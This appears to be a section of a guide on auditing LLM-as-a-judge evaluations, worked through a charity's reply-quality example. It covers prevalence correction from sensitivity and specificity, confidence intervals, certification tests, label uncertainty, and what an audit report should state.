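Between audits, the charity can estimate how many replies in a new batch are acceptable without labelling any. It can do this from the share that pass if it knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity at that cutoff. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of unacceptable replies that fail.

Let θ be the true share of acceptable replies and *p* the share that pass. Some of the passing replies are acceptable and some are not:

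*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If 40% of outputs pass, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.8, the true share of acceptable outputs is (0.4 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 29%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 286 are acceptable, and 257 of those pass. Of the 714 unacceptable outputs, 143 also pass. So 257 of the 400 accepted outputs are acceptable, or 64%. The correction estimates how many unacceptable outputs passed but can't identify which ones they are.

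With these error rates, the pass rate overstates the share of acceptable outputs when that share is below two thirds. When the share is above two thirds, the pass rate understates it, because the cutoff wrongly rejects more outputs than it wrongly accepts.

### When the correction becomes unstable

The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. Dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the measurements. The judges that Jain and colleagues tested on feedback to students had a sensitivity above 96% and mostly a specificity below 25%, so the denominator is about 0.21. With exactly those two values, each extra point in the pass rate adds almost five points to the estimate:

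| Share that pass | Estimated share acceptable |
|---|---|
| 94% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 100% |
| 97% | 105% |

An estimate above 100% or below 0% means that the pass rate is off by chance, or that the assumed error rates are wrong.

The correction can still work for such lenient judges if there is enough labelled data. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary of the same project, describes a regression that models each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The regression, fitted on five human-labelled datasets, reduced the largest error to 1.2%, about half that of the best 14-model panel.

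A strict cutoff can also make the denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) small. At the charity's cutoff of 9, sensitivity is about 0.30 and specificity about 0.98, so the denominator is 0.28. With 3.9% of replies passing, the estimated acceptable share is 6.8%. If specificity were 0.97, that estimate would fall to 3% and estimated precision would be 26%. If specificity were 0.99, they would be 10% and 77%. Measuring specificity to within one point would take about 750 labelled unacceptable replies, whereas labelling 100 published replies narrowed precision to between 41% and 61%. With a strict cutoff, labelling the replies that passed is therefore much better than inferring their quality from error rates.

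### Putting an interval on the corrected rate

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the standard error of θ:

√[ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + (1 − θ)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*) / *m*₀ + θ² × *Se*(1 − *Se*) / *m*₁ ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

*Se* is sensitivity, *Sp* is specificity and *n* is the number of outputs the judge has scored. People have labelled *m*₀ unacceptable outputs and *m*₁ acceptable ones to measure the error rates. The full method also adjusts slightly for small samples.

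In the 40% example, with 1,000 judged outputs and human labels for 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable outputs, the estimate of 29% has an interval from about 19% to 38%. Scoring more outputs with the judge would barely narrow it, since nearly 80% of the variance comes from the human-labelled sample, mostly from uncertainty about specificity. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. Their rule would put about 136 of the 200 labels on unacceptable outputs, which narrows the margin from 9.4 to 8.7 points.

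They say about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points, but their example is unusually favourable. Its corrected estimate is exactly zero, so the method cuts off the half of the interval that falls below zero.

In simulations, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues also estimated how often six models won comparisons on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a tenth of the human votes to measure the judge's error rates and repeated this with 100 random splits. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of splits. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

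The charity could instead label a random sample without the judge, using the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues work out when using the judge gives a more precise estimate, assuming it can score unlimited outputs. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, even in the best case, where half of the outputs are acceptable. For the charity's batch, where 7% are acceptable, both would have to be about 95%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

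### Error rates from a different population

Precision measured on one batch doesn't carry over to another with a different share of good outputs. Lee and colleagues prove that their correction does carry over, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In their simulations, half of the test outputs were correct, while the share of correct outputs in the labelled data varied from 25% to 75%. The other four methods they compared were biased when the two shares differed. One of these was the difference estimator used in prediction-powered inference, which adds the average gap between human and judge labels to the judge's result.

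That condition often fails with a cutoff because, as calculated earlier, the share of bad replies that pass depends on the batch. Suppose the charity measures its error rates at a cutoff of 8 on the batch with an average quality of 6.5, then applies the correction to new batches:

| Average quality of the new batch | Share that pass | Truly acceptable | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.9% | 2.3% | −5% |
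| 6.5 | 14.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7 | 24.0% | 15.9% | 24% |

On the weaker batch, the same judge has a higher specificity than the charity assumed, and on the stronger batch a lower one. The estimate of −5% is obviously wrong, but 24% looks plausible even though it is 50% higher than the true figure. If the pass rate changes noticeably, the charity needs new labels, and it should measure error rates separately for topics that differ in difficulty.

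### Certifying that the failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer needs to know only that failures are rarer than some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, provide a test for this. People label a small random sample, and a judge labels a much larger one. The human labels show what share of failures the judge flags, *t*, and what share of acceptable outputs it flags by mistake, *f*. If the true failure rate were exactly at the limit *L*, the judge would flag this share of outputs:

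*f* + (*t* − *f*) × *L*

The test certifies the system only if the judge flags fewer outputs than that by at least 1.645 standard errors, which allows a 5% risk of certifying a system that fails too often. The standard error includes the uncertainty in *t* and *f*, so fewer human labels make the test stricter.

Suppose the charity has improved its drafts and wants to show that fewer than 10% of its published replies are bad. Advisers label 200 replies, of which 14 are bad, and a second judge checks 2,000 others. This judge flags 90% of bad replies and 5% of good ones. If 10% of replies were bad, it would flag 13.5% of them all. Allowing for the margin of error, the charity passes only if the judge flags less than about 10.5%, which corresponds to a failure rate of 6.5%. A test using only the 200 human labels would also require a failure rate below 6.5%, so adding the judge doesn't make the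 test easier to pass. If the judge flagged only 2% of good replies, the charity could pass with a failure rate of 7.4%.

Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the risk of false certification to 5% plus terms that shrink as the samples grow, so the guarantee is approximate, although they describe it as a guarantee for finite samples. They acknowledge that the approximation may be less precise when there are very few labels or failures are rare. The guarantee assumes that both samples come from the same source and that the human labels are correct.

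Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot responses, and the rate of false certifications stayed at about the intended 5%. Good judges made it considerably easier to certify reliable systems than human labels alone did, but poor ones did not. Prediction-powered methods usually did better still. A version of the test that knew the judge's exact error rates was better at certifying reliable systems than all of these, so much of the shortfall comes from having to estimate those rates. They warn against using the same labels to choose a judge and certify a system.

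### Setting bounds on the judge's error rates

With few human labels, the estimates of the judge's error rates can be far off. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and both of the judge's error rates together, choosing the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable. They also restrict each error rate to a range calculated from the human labels. For example, if a judge flags 18 of 20 known failures, the method considers only detection rates between about 78% and 94%.

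These are 75% ranges, so they will often exclude the true value. Shen and colleagues accept some bias to get estimates that vary less. When failures are rare, the range for mistaken flags matters most. If 5% of outputs fail, an error of one percentage point in the share of good outputs the judge flags causes 19 times as much bias as the same error in the share of failures it flags.

This method reduced the mean squared error on toxic comments and chatbot safety by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The benefits were largest with few labels. These results are encouraging, but they come with no guarantee like the one for certification, because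 the theory covers error rates fixed at single values, not ranges estimated from the same labels.

### What the scores show without any labels

You can't tell from a pass rate alone how many outputs are acceptable. Suppose a judge passes 40% of one model's replies and 50% of another's. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.8, the true shares of acceptable replies are about 29% and 43%. If its sensitivity is 0.7 and its specificity is 0.9, they are about 50% and 67%. Both pairs of values fit the observed pass rates, and collecting more judge scores would not show which pair is correct.

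Vossler, Xia and colleagues prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (2025) that pass-or-fail verdicts are enough to rank models without labels if the judge has the same error rates for every model and passes good outputs more often than bad ones. If judges may treat their own outputs differently, ranking them takes at least two judges and four models. A judge that favours long replies could have different error rates for different models if one writes longer replies than the others.

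With three or more score levels, even the ranking can be impossible to recover. Here a judge has scored 100 replies from each of two models:

| | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | True average if every score is right | True average if the judge gives a third of true 3s a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 56 | 24 | 2.04 | 2.16 |
| Model B | 40 | 20 | 40 | 2.00 | 2.20 |

The scores are the same in both cases, but a different model is better in each. Vossler and colleagues prove that this problem remains even with unlimited data and any number of judges, unless further assumptions are made about the errors. Very large differences between models can still settle the ranking. For smaller differences, Vossler and colleagues recommend stating a range of plausible assumptions and checking whether the ranking holds across that range.

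Other checks without labels test whether a judge is coherent. SAGE, a test suite by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), checks whether a judge keeps the same preference between two answers and whether its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C). Failing such a test is good evidence against a judge, but passing is weak evidence for it, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would pass both.

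Agreement among judges can also mislead when they share errors. For example, Kohli's nine judges were wrong on about 9% of the items where all nine agreed. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This can stop near-duplicate judges from dominating a panel, but it may also penalize accurate judges for agreeing.

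Google's guidance on auditing judges combines checks with and without labels. As Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports, it has three parts:

- Score the same output several times, and treat large swings as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous.
- Compare the judge with human experts using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.
- Use separate judges for separate criteria, and run at least two different models on each output to spot deterioration without immediate human review.

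Even the comparison with experts doesn't show what share of the charity's published replies are acceptable, so the charity would need the audit as well.

### When the human labels are uncertain

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but people disagree. Even one adviser may find two labels reasonable for the same reply. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). For example, a reply might be acceptable for a tenant who has already contacted a lawyer but not for one who hasn't, and the rubric may not specify which to assume.

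Forcing the adviser to pick one label hides cases where more than one label is reasonable. If people tend to label unclear cases "acceptable" and the judge tends to label them "unacceptable", they will appear to disagree even when both would mark the same labels as reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the full set of reasonable labels from forced choices alone, unless the instructions explain how to resolve unclear cases.

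One study compared eight models on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. It selected the best judge by agreement with forced-choice labels, then measured how well that judge's decisions matched people's when filtering out any text that enough raters could reasonably call toxic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on agreement, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which ranked second from last on agreement.

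The 30% figure relies partly on simulated human responses. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers used a range of assumptions to simulate which other labels people would have accepted. The models answered both kinds of question, and they differed widely in how they resolved unclear cases. So the problem is real, but we don't know how large it usually is.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it or, failing that, asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. For existing forced-choice labels, they recovered most of the missing information by asking both the forced-choice and the mark-all question about 100 items. If no more labels can be collected, they suggest comparing the full distribution of human labels with the judge's, instead of only the most common label.

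Suppose the charity samples 100 published replies, and the advisers label 46 acceptable, 44 unacceptable and 10 "either is reasonable". Precision is then 46% or 56%, depending on how the charity counts the last group. Labelling more replies would reduce the sampling error but not this difference. For legal advice, the charity would be sensible to decide before the audit that "either" counts as unacceptable, and to improve the rubric where such cases are common.

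### What an audit report should state

A reader who did not run the pipeline needs enough detail to interpret the results and repeat the audit:

- the judge's version, prompt, rubric and sampling settings, the cutoff, and any rules for averaging or retrying
- how many outputs the judge scored, how many passed, and the dates
- how many accepted and rejected outputs people labelled, how the auditor chose them, and whether the labellers could see the scores
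- precision and the estimated number of good outputs missed, each with an interval, and broken down by topic where there are enough labels
- for any corrected pass rate, the uncorrected rate, the sensitivity and specificity used, and the outputs on which someone measured them
- how often two people gave the same output the same label, and how the report counts unclear cases
- what has changed since the previous audit
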